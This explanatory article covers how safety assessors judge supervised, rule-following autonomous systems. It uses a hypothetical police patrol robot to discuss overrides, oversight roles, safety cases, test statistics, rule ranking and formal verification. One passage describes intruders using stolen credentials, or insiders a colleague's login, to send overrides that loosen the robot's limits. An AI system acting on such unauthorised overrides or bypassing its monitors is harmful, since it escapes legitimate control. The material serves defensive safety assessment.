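# Safety assessment of supervised, rule-following autonomous systems, and what authorised override changes

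## What is a supervised rule-following system, and what counts as an override?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions for a period without a person deciding each one. Examples include driverless taxis, warehouse vehicles, some military drones and software agents that do office work. Most have a rule set, the written or programmed limits and duties that the system should obey. Many also have a supervisor, a person who watches the system and can intervene. Safety assessors usually assume that the rules will stay in force and that the supervisor can act. But the supervisor, owner, manufacturer or a government can nearly always set the rules aside or rewrite them. This is a greater problem with police robots, because one police force may own the robot, supervise it and decide when to lift its limits, and the force's own conduct may later be in dispute.

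ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), the current edition of the international standard vocabulary for robotics, defines autonomy as the ability to perform intended tasks based on current state and sensing, without human intervention. The draft of the next edition, ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2025), keeps that wording. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) use "autonomy" only for systems driven by artificial intelligence, and "automation" for machines that follow fixed rules to predictable results. ISO's broader definition suits safety assessment better, because a machine with a fixed program can still injure someone.

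A hypothetical patrol robot works at a transport hub, a large station with trains, buses and shops. Its rules allow it to approach, warn and follow people, but it must keep one metre away from everyone and never block an exit. It carries an irritant spray, which it may use only with a supervisor's approval. The supervisor sits in a control room with the robot's video feed and a panel of controls. The transport police own the robot, a duty commander directs the shift, and the manufacturer maintains the software.

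### Where the rules sit

A programmed constraint is a rule that engineers write directly into the software that plans the robot's movements. They mark the exits on the robot's internal map, and the planner then rejects any route that ends on the marked floor. ISO calls the result a "restricted space" and notes that, for mobile machines, software limits in the internal map can set its bounds. Such a rule is easy to inspect, but it protects only the exits marked on the map, and not, for example, an unmarked service door that staff have propped open for the evening.

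A runtime monitor is a separate component that checks each proposed action against the rules and blocks or replaces those that break them. For example, if the robot's controller proposes a step forward and the monitor calculates that the step would leave 80 centimetres between the robot and a passenger, the monitor substitutes a halt. The check doesn't depend on how the controller arrived at its proposal, so engineers can use a monitor with a controller that nobody fully understands. But the monitor needs accurate sensors and control of the motors, and it can block the spray only if the designers routed the spray commands through it.

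The rules can also be written instructions to a learned model, a program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from code that engineers wrote line by line. The instruction might be "never block an exit", and the model has to work out what counts as blocking. An instruction like this can cover cases that no engineer listed, such as a queue that makes a door unusable from two metres away. However, nobody can point to a line of code that enforces the rule. Liu and Xu write that older programmed machines had transparent logic that people could override by modifying the code, whereas learned systems derive their decisions from data and are often opaque.

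One robot may combine all of these, with exits on the map, a monitor for the one-metre distance and written instructions about when to issue a warning. Anyone who wants to change its behaviour has to know which part holds the rule. If an owner edits the written instructions to allow half a metre, the robot may still halt at one metre because the monitor's limit has not changed.

### Approval, supervision and review

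Writers on human control often describe a person as "in the loop" or "on the loop". *Humanwashing* (2026) traces the image to control engineering, where an early drawing by Sheridan and colleagues extended a machine's circuit of sensors and actuators so that a person could monitor, operate or reprogram it. Later authors also used "loop" for the flow of information to the operator. A supervisor who sees the patrol robot's video but whose stop button has failed is inside the information loop and outside the control loop. When a manufacturer uses the phrase "human in the loop", readers cannot tell from the phrase alone which loop it means.

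Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose asking what the person's contribution causes instead of where the person stands. When a person must approve each act, they are a "gate", and the process produces no output without their contribution. When a person supervises, they are a "switch", and the system goes ahead by default unless they prevent, modify or override what it does. Baum and Laux point to a well-known scale of automation on which a level 5 computer acts if the human approves, while a level 6 computer gives the human a limited time to veto. The two levels are adjacent on the scale, but silence blocks the action at level 5 and allows it at level 6. If a patrol robot's supervisor looks away for ten seconds, the robot won't use its spray under an approval rule, but it will spray somebody under a veto rule.

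Review after the fact is weaker still, because a person who reads the logs each evening can change how the robot behaves tomorrow but cannot undo what it did today. Baum and Laux count supervision as real-time if the person can intervene before the output takes effect, so a decision held overnight for a reviewer's check still qualifies, though with a delay. They add an anticipatory form, in which people set limits and permissions in advance and revise them from experience. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) predicts that periodic review and advance limits will become more common, because they scale better as systems act more on their own.

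The same person can hold several of these roles at once. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that asks for confirmation before it changes lane, picks its own route unless somebody overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene. The patrol robot's supervisor is likewise a gate for the spray, a switch when the robot follows someone, and no check on a swerve that takes a fifth of a second. An assessor therefore has to ask for each function whether the robot is supervised. Liu and Xu recommend a similar grading by risk, in which the machine handles routine tasks, a person supervises tasks with moderate risks, and a person makes the decision when the risks are grave. Baum and Laux stress that a person in the right position also needs the information, the capacity and the authority to use it.

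### Remote control is not autonomy

A person chooses a remotely controlled robot's actions from a distance. In July 2016 the Dallas police fixed plastic explosive to a bomb-disposal robot, sent it into a parking garage and killed a barricaded gunman. Sinclair (2018) opens *Proposed Rules to Determine the Legal Use of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Platforms* with this case and specifies that the robot was remotely controlled. The police decided to use it and detonated the charge themselves. Sinclair distinguishes remotely operated robots from semi-autonomous ones, where a human controller and the onboard computer share the work, and from fully autonomous ones, which adjust to what they sense and act without human input.

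Public debate often fails to distinguish between these systems, partly because "robot" covers them all. The ISO draft is also inconsistent. It lists a teleoperated manipulator among devices that are not robots, yet defines teleoperation as real-time human control of a robot's motion, with bomb disposal as an example. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* criticises the interchangeable use of several distinct military terms for any weapon without constant human control.

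The United States Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), distinguishes remotely operated, semi-autonomous and autonomous systems. An operator actively controls a remotely operated platform from elsewhere. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention, and it still counts as autonomous if an operator can override it. These definitions concern military targeting, so they apply to an irritant spray only by analogy. The White House has ordered a review of the directive.

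Safety assessment of a remotely controlled robot mainly concerns the operator's judgement, the video quality and the delay on the radio link. For an autonomous robot, it also concerns the choices the software makes when nobody is steering.

Whether a system counts as autonomous can depend on policy as much as on engineering. Just Security describes the Altius drones made by the American arms company Anduril, which could by some measures count as autonomous. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, however, they do not engage until an operator makes the final decision. The patrol robot may be in the same position. If its software can already recognise a person, aim and fire, then only the approval rule keeps the spray from being an autonomous function, and anyone who can delete that rule can make it autonomous without changing the hardware.

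### Four kinds of override

An authorised override is an intervention, by someone entitled to make it, that sets aside or changes what the system would do under its rules. The supervisor is not overriding the system when approving the spray in a case where the rules call for approval. Engineers also use "override" when the system overrules a person. In the semi-autonomous mode that ISO describes, a person's steering can override the program, or the program can override the person to avoid a collision. Here, only interventions by people count as overrides.

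A stop command makes the system cease acting and go to a safe state. For example, if a supervisor sees the robot following a lost child and presses the stop button, the robot stops following the child and locks its spray. Stopping in place may not be safe, since a robot that freezes in a doorway blocks an exit. The European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out the human-oversight article of the EU's AI Act, which includes a stop button or similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state, and the power to disregard, override or reverse its output. The article's duties for high-risk systems apply only from December 2027.

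In a takeover, a person controls the system directly, as when the supervisor spends two minutes steering the robot around a pile of luggage by joystick. The designers have to decide whether the one-metre rule still applies while a human is steering. A supervisor need not have the power to take over. The German Road Traffic Act, published online by the Bundesministerium der Justiz, defines the technical supervisor of an autonomous vehicle as the natural person who can deactivate it and clear it to carry out manoeuvres. The definition covers a stop command and an approval power, but does not include steering.

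An exception permits an act that the rules would otherwise forbid. For example, when smoke fills a corridor, the commander may permit the robot to block the corridor's entrance for five minutes to keep passengers out, although the entrance is also an exit. The person who can grant an exception may work far from any control room. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that the US Department of Homeland Security now lets its chief AI officer waive any requirement of its AI directive, including the prohibitions. The officer must consult others and document the reasons, and cannot waive law, regulation or government-wide policy. Such a waiver may cover a whole use of AI rather than a single act, and an exception without an end date is hard to distinguish from a new rule.

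A rule change alters the rule set or the software itself, for one machine or a whole fleet. For example, if the manufacturer sends out an update that cuts the minimum distance from one metre to half a metre, every patrol robot of that model comes closer to people the next morning. Rule changes can also tighten limits, as when a regulator orders all operators to disable the spray. ISO separates the task program, which defines a particular job, from the control program, which defines the machine's capabilities and responses. Usually only the manufacturer can modify the control program after installation. If the one-metre limit is in the control program, the transport police cannot change it themselves.

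The powers could fall to different people in many ways. For the patrol robot, a plausible allocation looks like this:

| Override | Supervisor | Commander or owner | Manufacturer | Public authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop command | At any moment | Withdraws the robot from service | Shuts down a defective fleet | Orders the robot out of use |
| Takeover | If trained to steer | Assigns an officer on the spot | Technician, during a fault | Rarely, in an emergency |
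| Exception | Only if the owner delegates it | The usual holder | Unlocks a built-in limit on request | Grants a waiver or permit |
| Rule change | No | Patrol area, hours, written instructions | Control software and monitor | Law or licence conditions |

When the owner is a police force, the commander, owner and public authority may all be the same organisation. In that case, powers are less separated than they appear in the table.

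The table does not include intruders, although an intruder may do exactly the same things. Every override reaches the system along an override path, which consists of the people, credentials, software and communication links that carry it. Someone who steals the commander's password can send a command that the robot cannot distinguish from the commander's own. An authorised override differs from an intrusion in that the person making it is entitled to do so. The Department of Defense accordingly treats interference by unauthorised parties as a hazard to test against, while it requires clear procedures for trained operators to switch functions on and off. Insiders can also exceed their authority. For example, a supervisor who is authorised to stop the robot might use a colleague's login to shorten its following distance, which the supervisor has no authority to do.

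### Rule-following, safety and legitimate control

Following the rules, being safe and being under legitimate control are three different properties, and the patrol robot can have any of them without the others. It could follow every rule, including staying one metre from people, and still endanger a man at the platform edge who steps back from it onto the track. It could also break the one-metre rule by passing within half a metre of a passenger to let a stretcher through, which would probably make everyone safer. Tests of the one-metre rule cannot show whether the robot is safe in such cases. Assessors need a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

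Whether someone has the right to control the robot is separate from whether it follows its rules or causes injury. An intruder could have the robot follow a woman round the hub for an hour, keeping one metre away, never standing in front of an exit and never using the spray. The robot would obey its rule set throughout and might injure nobody, but the intruder would have no right to direct it. A commander with every necessary credential could permit the spray in a packed stairwell, where a rush for the doors might hurt more people than the irritant. The credential shows only that the software will accept the commander's order. Inspecting the robot cannot establish whether the order was lawful or who can hold the commander to account for it.

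## How do assessors decide whether such a system is safe enough?

The developer of an autonomous system usually writes a safety case, because no single test settles whether the system is safe. An assessor then decides whether the case's argument is good enough to justify using the system. The University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy publishes a detailed method for building such cases, known as SACE. The current version, *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), adopts a British defence standard's definition, which requires a safety case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". A case that holds in one setting may fail in another. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a humanoid care robot in a retirement home, which may be physically identical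 to a robot in a factory and still have different hazards.

### The parts of a safety case

A safety case consists of a claim, an argument for the claim, evidence for the argument, and the assumptions they all depend on. Koopman (2021) gives the example of a driverless car with the claim "System avoids pedestrians". The argument is that the car detects pedestrians and manoeuvres to avoid them, and the evidence comes from tests, analysis and simulations. Because the claim is broad, Koopman splits it into smaller ones: the car detects pedestrians, it steers around those it has detected, and it stops if it can't steer around them. Engineers often draw the result in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram in which claims branch into smaller claims until each branch ends in evidence. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025)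 stress that the arguments hold only while the stated context holds.

Suppose the developer of the patrol robot claims that it is acceptably safe on the hub's main concourse during opening hours. The developer defines this as injuring someone in fewer than one in 100,000 encounters, where an encounter is any occasion on which a person comes within five metres of the moving robot. A short safety case might look like this:

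| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot detects people in time | A camera and a laser scanner make up for each other's weaknesses | 1,000 staged encounters with no injury and nobody missed | The public look and move like the volunteers |
| It does not run into them | The runtime monitor halts it before it comes within one metre | Braking tests and an inspection of the monitor | The floor gives as much grip as in the tests, and nobody has changed the limit |
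| It does not trap anyone | The planner rejects routes that end in front of a marked exit | A survey of the exits and a set of route tests | Staff report every change to the exits |
| It does not spray anyone by mistake | The spray needs a supervisor's approval | Tests of the lock and drills with supervisors | The supervisor can see enough to judge |

An assessor might well start with the last column. The third row fails because staff propped the service door open in the evening, even though the planner works as the engineers intended. The fourth row depends on a person the developer may never have met.

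The developer also has to defend the figure of one in 100,000. Hawkins and colleagues take the definition of "sufficiently safe" as an input to their method, because it depends on law, ethics and what the affected people will tolerate. They describe a consultation by the UK Law Commission that offered three standards for self-driving cars: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who causes no at-fault accidents, or safer than the average driver. No option won a majority. Even if the patrol robot met its target on average, it might hit wheelchair users far more often than anyone else. Some writers therefore propose judging performance in each specific scenario, which should help distribute risk fairly.

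### From the operating context to safety requirements

SACE has eight stages, which developers revisit as the design changes. They begin with the operating context, which covers what the system does by itself, the conditions in which it does so, and the scenarios it may meet. Much of the difficulty is choosing the level of detail. A description of an office that lists only "walls" and "doors" misses that a laser scanner may not detect a glass door, but listing every combination of features would make the analysis impossible to finish. "Passengers" is probably too coarse a category for the patrol robot, since a child, a wheelchair user and a man asleep on the floor look different to a detector.

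Hawkins and colleagues accept that nobody can list every scenario in a complex, open setting such as a city street. Developers design no safeguards for the scenarios they miss, so the guidance recommends finding more of them through simulation, comparison with field data, and review by people with varied experience.

The developers next identify hazardous scenarios, mainly by examining the system's decisions. At each decision point, they compare the real state of the world with the state the system has registered, and work out what each option would lead to. Hawkins and colleagues consider a robot with an object in its path. The robot can continue, slow down, change course or stop. If it continues, it hits the object whether or not its sensors have registered it. If it slows down, the collision is less severe. Stopping prevents the collision but may create an obstruction, which could be worse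 at the foot of a staircase just after a train has arrived. Severity also depends on the victim and the floor. An impact that bruises an adult may break a small child's bones, and wheels slip on a wet surface.

The developers record each hazardous scenario as an activity, a state of the environment and a decision. For example, the patrol robot is following someone, another passenger steps out from behind a pillar, and the robot keeps its speed. The record does not include any mistaken picture of the world the robot may have had, because faults in the brakes or the planning software could cause the same collision.

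The developers use these scenarios to write a safe operating concept, which specifies how the whole machine must behave to be safe. It may include a reduced operating domain, which is a narrower set of conditions for use when something has gone wrong. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a driverless shuttle that loses its long-range sensors and continues at low speed, using its short-range sensors, until it has taken its passengers somewhere safe. The patrol robot could similarly return slowly to its charging bay if its scanner failed, instead of stopping in the crowd.

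The fourth stage turns requirements on the whole machine into requirements on its parts. For example, a rule that the patrol robot must stop one metre from a person becomes separate requirements for the detector, the computer and the brakes. Suppose the robot travels at 1.5 metres per second, takes 0.4 seconds to react and brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared. It covers 0.6 metres before it starts to brake and 0.75 metres while braking, or 1.35 metres in total. To stop one metre from a person standing still, it must detect them at 2.35 metres. If the person is walking towards it at the same speed, they cover another 2.1 metres during the 1.4 seconds it takes to stop, so the detector needs a range of almost 4.5 metres.

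Hawkins and colleagues describe a similar calculation for the gap between two cars and require developers to document and validate its assumptions about braking and friction. They also warn that the intent of a requirement can get lost as engineers break it down. For example, a detector might meet the 4.5-metre requirement for every standing adult but miss someone who has collapsed.

### Design, failures and unfamiliar conditions

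The design stage covers how the system will cope with surprises and faults. Developers commonly add redundancy, which means extra components to compensate when one fails. But two identical cameras have the same weaknesses, so Hawkins and colleagues also call for diversity, such as components from different teams or with different specifications. They also treat runtime monitors as a design choice that needs its own justification. A monitor should be independent of the component it checks, although it may use the same inputs. For the patrol robot, sharing inputs is a serious weakness, because if the monitor and the controller both rely on one camera, neither will react to a person the camera has missed.

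In the sixth stage, analysts look for hazards that remain or that the design itself has introduced. A machine can meet every listed requirement and still do something dangerous that the list doesn't cover. In one example from the guidance, engineers discover that a shuttle's cameras work poorly in bright, low-angle sunlight, so the shuttle may drive too close to the footpath. Analysts go through the design with guidewords such as "more", "less" and "other than", and ask how each could apply. For example, they ask whether a detector could report more people than are present, or fewer. Hawkins and colleagues suggest adding "intermittent" and "erroneous but credible" for autonomous systems. Applying "intermittent" might reveal that a patrol robot loses track of a passenger for half a second each time a pillar blocks its view. If the engineers change the design to fix this, they must repeat the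 analysis, because the fix may introduce new hazards.

No developer can guarantee that the system will stay within its operating context, so the seventh stage covers what happens outside it. The system has to detect that it is leaving, which may be hard when the boundary is vague. Hawkins and colleagues describe a farm robot that can work in rain but not snow, and has no clear point at which to stop as rain turns to sleet and then snow. A safety margin helps, so a drone that can fly in winds of up to 15 kilometres an hour might treat 12 as its limit. If the patrol robot's context excludes dense crowds, its software could use a cautious estimate of density and wait a few minutes before resuming, so that it doesn't switch back and forth.

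Once outside familiar conditions, the system needs a strategy to minimise risk. It might return to those conditions, go into a safe mode or hand control to a person. A handover takes time. Hawkins and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers needed around 35 seconds to stabilise the steering of an automated car. They also warn about unsafe overrides, in which an operator misunderstands a safe action, takes control and makes the situation more dangerous.

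The last stage is verification, when developers gather evidence that the system meets its requirements. Tests on the real machine in the real setting are the most directly relevant, but they cover only a sample of what might happen. Simulation allows many more runs, including ones too dangerous to stage, but developers need to show that the simulator resembles the world. They can also use mathematical proof, which covers every case within a model but depends on the model being accurate. Hawkins and colleagues recommend combining proof with testing. They want test plans to cover the requirements, the features of the setting, the scenarios and the rare but dangerous "edge cases".

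SACE covers work before deployment and focuses on a single machine. A developer who wants to run ten cooperating patrol robots, or keep the safety case valid over years of use, needs additional methods.

### Machine-learned components

The patrol robot's person detector is probably a learned model. Its developers collect images, label the people in them, and train the model to reproduce the labels, hoping it will also work on new images. The training data largely take the place of the specification used for ordinary software. A single high-definition video frame contains over six million numbers, so nobody can test every possible input.

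York's companion method, AMLAS, deals with such components in six stages. Paterson and colleagues begin with the component's role in the system, because a model is only safe or unsafe in a particular use. Missing a face may hardly matter in a photo album, but it may lead to a collision if the patrol robot's detector does it. Developers then translate the system's safety requirements into requirements that suit a learned model. "Detect people at 4.5 metres" might become a limit on how many video frames in a row the detector can miss the same person, with a list of lighting conditions in which the limit must hold.

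The next three stages cover the data, the training and the verification of the model. For the data, an assessor would ask whether the images include children, wheelchair users, people in long winter coats and people lying on the ground. For verification, the developers test the model on images not used in training. If it fails on people lying down, they may have to revise the requirements, collect more images and retrain it. In the sixth stage, deployment, the developers check that the component still meets the safety requirements inside the complete machine. Paterson and colleagues show why this is necessary with the example of a road-sign detector, which may recognise a stop sign correctly but put it in the wrong place, so that a car brakes on a motorway for a sign that applies only to the exit.

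AMLAS mainly addresses models that learn from labelled examples before deployment, and Paterson and colleagues say that generative models such as large language models are not their primary concern. If the patrol robot uses a language model to interpret its written instructions about warnings, a developer can't apply AMLAS to that part as it stands.

### What a clean test record proves

The first row of the draft safety case relies on 1,000 staged encounters without an injury, which is weaker evidence than it may appear. Suppose the robot has a fixed probability *p* of injuring someone in each encounter, and the encounters are independent. The probability of *n* encounters without an injury is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest injury rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians set this probability to 5% and solve for *p*:

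(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With 1,000 clean encounters, the 95% upper bound is about 0.3% per encounter. The true rate may be far lower, but the tests cannot show this. If the robot meets 2,000 people a day, a rate of 0.3% would mean six injuries a day.

The developer claimed an injury rate below one in 100,000 encounters. Demonstrating this would take about 300,000 encounters without an injury, which one robot would need 150 days to collect at 2,000 encounters a day. If it injured one person in that time, the number needed would rise to roughly 474,000. The robot would also have to work among the public for months before anyone had shown that it was safe.

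The calculation assumes that the encounters are independent. If the 1,000 runs came from 20 volunteers who each walked past the robot 50 times, and detection depends mainly on a person's build and clothing, each volunteer's later passes add little information. In the extreme case, the runs are equivalent to only 20 independent trials, and the upper bound rises from 0.3% to about 14%. The trials must also resemble real use, and volunteers who know they are in a test seldom run for a train or drop a suitcase in the robot's path.

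The calculation also assumes that the system does not change. If engineers retrain the detector or change the rules after 200,000 encounters, they cannot add the next 100,000 to the total and claim a rate of one in 100,000, because the two sets of results come from different systems. They would have to argue separately that the old results still apply.

Developers can reduce testing by reasoning about components. If the camera and the scanner each miss one person in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both will miss the same person only once in a million encounters. But if glare from a polished floor blinds both, they may fail together almost as often as either fails alone. An assessor should therefore demand evidence that the sensors fail for different reasons, rather than accept the presence of two sensors as proof. Simulation can easily supply 300,000 encounters, but the 3/*n* bound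 then applies to the simulated robot, and the developer still has to justify applying it to the real one.

### UL 4600 and standards for public spaces

UL 4600 is a standard for autonomous products from the American standards body UL. It requires a safety case that covers prescribed topics, but it does not set a pass mark such as a maximum injury rate. The third edition, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), calls the thing under assessment the "item", because safety may depend on infrastructure, services and support processes as well as the vehicle. For the patrol robot, the item would include the radio network and the maintenance contract. The developer must also consider foreseeable misuse and abuse, and physical attacks such as damage to a sensor. For information security, the standard requires a security plan but leaves most of the detail to other documents.

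UL 4600 covers vehicles that operate without human supervision, so it fits the supervised patrol robot poorly in one important respect. It does not address how far a human supervisor reduces or adds to the risk. The robot must carry out a change of control correctly, but whether the person is alert and able to take over is out of scope. A manufacturer therefore cannot use conformity with the standard to show that the control room makes the robot safe.

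UL 4600 also leans towards road vehicles. In the first edition, *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), UL included long lists of prompts for light road vehicles and noted that many would also suit other ground vehicles. The third edition added trucks (UL Standards & Engagement, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023). UL expects later standards to adapt the general framework to particular products.

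Other rules on robots and machinery may not cover police machines. The 2014 edition of ISO 13482, the international standard for personal care robots, excluded military and "public force" robots. The EU's Machinery Directive of 2006 excludes machinery specially designed and built for military or police purposes. A patrol robot for a shopping centre may therefore fall under the directive while a version built specially for the police does not. The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, is due to replace the directive on 20 January 2027. A police force buying a robot should check the scope of each text before relying on a manufacturer's certificate.

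### Gaps in assurance for AI-based systems

Even a developer who follows all of this guidance will have a weaker case than the developer of a conventional machine. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, a paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) argue that assurance for autonomous AI systems has gaps that engineers must close to reach integrity comparable with that of conventional safety-critical systems. They trace the gaps to uncertainty in the assurance arguments and propose extensions to existing methods, which they say "may go some way" to reducing the gaps if combined in one framework. In a seminar abstract for the Safety-Critical Systems Club, Burton contrasts deterministic safety engineering with assurance in an open world, where developers cannot know in advance everything that a system will face.

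McDermid and colleagues also find that existing general frameworks for autonomous systems mostly lack objective criteria for judging compliance. Two competent assessors could read the patrol robot's safety case and disagree about whether 1,000 staged encounters are enough, and the frameworks would not settle the dispute.

Another criticism is that assessors look too narrowly at the machine. Drawing on 22 demonstrator projects, Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025) argue in *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments* that safety assurance often concentrates on technical measures such as overall performance and neglects the surrounding people and organisations. An autonomous ship, for example, depends on ports, docking, maintenance and navigation services, and poor interaction between them can create hazards. In the transport hub, a cleaner might move the robot's charging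 bay in front of an exit, or a shift change might leave nobody watching the video. The York centre has since published a broader approach, the BIG argument, which Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World-first comprehensive safety argument to assure AI* describes as covering both the technical and sociotechnical levels.

### When a safety case becomes advocacy

The person who writes a safety case usually wants the system to go into use. The format may make this bias worse, because the writer starts with the conclusion and then looks for evidence to support it. After a fire destroyed a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006 and killed all 14 people on board, a British inquiry found that the organisations that had prepared the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was safe anyway. Paterson and colleagues recommend reusable argument patterns because they save effort and spread good practice,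 but caution that reusing an argument in an unsuitable setting can be dangerous.

Hawkins and colleagues also observe that the people who accept a risk are often not the people who bear it. Engineers decide that a driverless car is safe enough, but the people at risk are its passengers and other road users. With a police robot, the force and the manufacturer might agree on a level of risk for passengers who had no part in the decision.

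Independent review is the most obvious remedy, though its value depends on who does it and what they check. Hawkins and colleagues would vary the level of independence with the risk, so a high-risk design may need reviewers from another organisation. UL 4600 is less strict. According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide by a principal contributor to the standard, the independent assessor need not be external and mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable. The developer's own team can do the detailed technical assessment. This would be a weak safeguard for a robot that can spray people, since an audit could find every document in order even if nobody independent had checked whether the volunteers resembled the public.

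Assessors can also require the writer to argue against the case. SACE diagrams mark certain steps that need a separate argument for trusting them, such as the step of showing that the list of hazards is complete. Some assurance engineers go further and record "defeaters", specific reasons a claim might be false, and leave the claim open until someone has answered them. A defeater for the patrol robot's first claim might be that none of the 1,000 staged encounters involved a person on the floor.

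Koopman describes a remedy that continues after approval. Under UL 4600, developers attach safety performance indicators to the claims in the safety case and monitor whether the claims remain valid. For the patrol robot, one indicator could be how many times a week it comes within one metre of a moving passenger. If the developer predicted two in the safety case and the logs record forty, the developer has to reconsider the claim, even if nobody has been hurt.

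## How can anyone show that a system follows its rules?

The patrol robot's safety case includes claims such as "it does not trap anyone", which hold only if the robot keeps to its rules. Before the robot goes into use, engineers can try to prove that its decision-making program never picks a forbidden act. They can fit a runtime monitor that steps in while the robot is working. They can also test the robot, or the learned model that steers it, in many situations and record what it does. All of these methods need rules precise enough to check, and writing the rules that precisely often reveals conflicts between them.

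### Two rules that cannot both hold

Engineers often write such rules in temporal logic, a notation for what must be true over time. The symbol □ means "at every moment". If *dᵢ* is the distance from the robot to person *i*, and *Z* is the marked floor in front of the exits, the patrol robot's two main rules become:

- Keep one metre away: □ (*dᵢ* ≥ 1 metre for every person *i*)
- Never block an exit: □ (the robot is not on *Z*)

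The formulas resolve ambiguities in the English rules, but not always well. The exit rule now forbids the robot to cross the marked floor even for a second, so a robot that starts its shift behind an exit could never leave. Engineers might instead forbid it to stand there for more than three seconds. Under the distance rule, a parked robot is in violation if a passenger walks up to it.

Suppose the robot is in a dead-end passage two metres wide, with an exit at the far end and marked floor for the last two metres before the door. A crowd enters from the open end and heads for the exit, filling the passage from wall to wall. When the front row is 2.5 metres from the door, no position satisfies both rules, because the robot must be at least 2 metres from the door to stay off the marked floor and at most 1.5 metres from it to keep one metre from the crowd. If we ignore the robot's own size,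 it can follow both rules only while the front row is at least three metres from the door.

If the programmers treated both rules as absolute, the planner has no permitted action left. The robot's behaviour then depends on how the code handles an empty list of options, a case the programmers may never have considered.

### Ranking the rules

One solution comes from the self-driving-car company nuTonomy. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, treat each rule as a score for how badly an outcome breaks it, with zero for full compliance. A "rulebook" is a set of such rules with an order of priority. No outcome is completely forbidden, so the planner can always choose the least bad option.

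The way a rule scores violations affects how a car behaves. If a speed rule records only whether the car ever exceeded the limit, a car that has already done so can't improve its score by slowing down. Censi and colleagues therefore suggest scoring the time spent above the limit. For an unavoidable collision with a person, they suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to the person's body, so that the car still brakes as hard as it can.

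For the patrol robot, the distance score could be the number of metres by which it falls short of one metre, and the exit score could be how far it has moved onto the marked floor. When the crowd is 2.5 metres from the door, three of the robot's options score as follows:

| Robot's distance from the door | Distance from the crowd | Distance score | Exit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 0.5 m | 0.5 | 0 |
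| 1.75 m | 0.75 m | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1.5 m | 1 m | 0 | 0.5 |

When one rule outranks another, the planner compares options on the higher rule and uses the lower one only to break ties. If the exit rule ranks higher, the robot stays two metres from the door and lets people come within half a metre. If the distance rule ranks higher, it backs half a metre onto the marked floor. Neither ranking leads to the compromise in the middle row. If the engineers leave the two rules unranked, the planner may choose any of the three options. Censi and colleagues regard this freedom as useful for details nobody cares about, but passengers would care which option the planner chose here. Engineers can also give the rules equal rank and add the scores. With equal weights, each option here totals 0.5, so the sum doesn't decide between them either.

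The exit rule should probably rank higher, since a blocked exit can trap a crowd in a fire, while a robot half a metre away is mostly unpleasant. But a robot off the marked floor is still in everyone's way if it stands in the middle of a two-metre passage, and its scores are the same there as against the wall. The engineers could get it to move to the wall by adding a rule at the bottom of the ranking that favours the widest gap for people to pass. Censi and colleagues prove that adding a rule at the bottom preserves every strict preference the rulebook already had. Adding one higher up can reverse earlier choices.

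Ranking the rules is a value judgement, however precise the notation. In one of the paper's examples, a car must hit either an object in its own lane or an oncoming vehicle in the opposite lane. The rulebook gives avoiding collisions that are the car's fault priority over avoiding collisions that others cause, so the car stays in its lane. This protects the manufacturer from liability, but the car would stay in its lane even if that collision were more harmful. According to the paper, nationwide regulations based on public discourse should ideally set the priorities. A police force that buys a patrol robot might set them itself.

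### Proving what the program will choose

Once the rules have an order, engineers can try to prove that the robot's program respects it. Formal verification uses mathematics to establish that a system meets a specification. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) describes one form of it, model checking, as extremely successful in computer science. A model-checking tool takes a model that defines every way the system can run and checks whether a logical property holds in all of them. If the property fails, the tool can usually show a sequence of steps that breaks it.

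A complete model of the concourse would have to include the wheels, the floor and the public, which is far too much to check. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, avoid this by dividing the machine in two and applying the model checker to only one part, a program called a rational agent. The agent makes the high-level choices using its goals, its plans for reaching them, and stored "beliefs" about the world. A separate control system handles continuous work such as steering and braking.

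The engineers first list every input the agent could receive from its sensors. The checker then tries all combinations of them, including some that may never occur, so the engineers needn't predict how passengers will behave. This takes a lot of computation, since 20 yes-or-no inputs have 2²⁰ combinations at a single moment, or slightly more than a million. If the engineers know something about the setting, for example that two doors never open together, they can add it as an explicit assumption and prove more.

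Dennis and colleagues also change the property to be proved. They replace □ ¬bad, meaning that nothing bad ever happens in the world, with □ B ¬bad, where B stands for what the agent believes. A successful proof shows that the agent never deliberately makes a choice that it believes to be unsafe. For the patrol robot, the property might be that whenever the agent chooses an act, no other available act scores better under the ranking, given the agent's beliefs.

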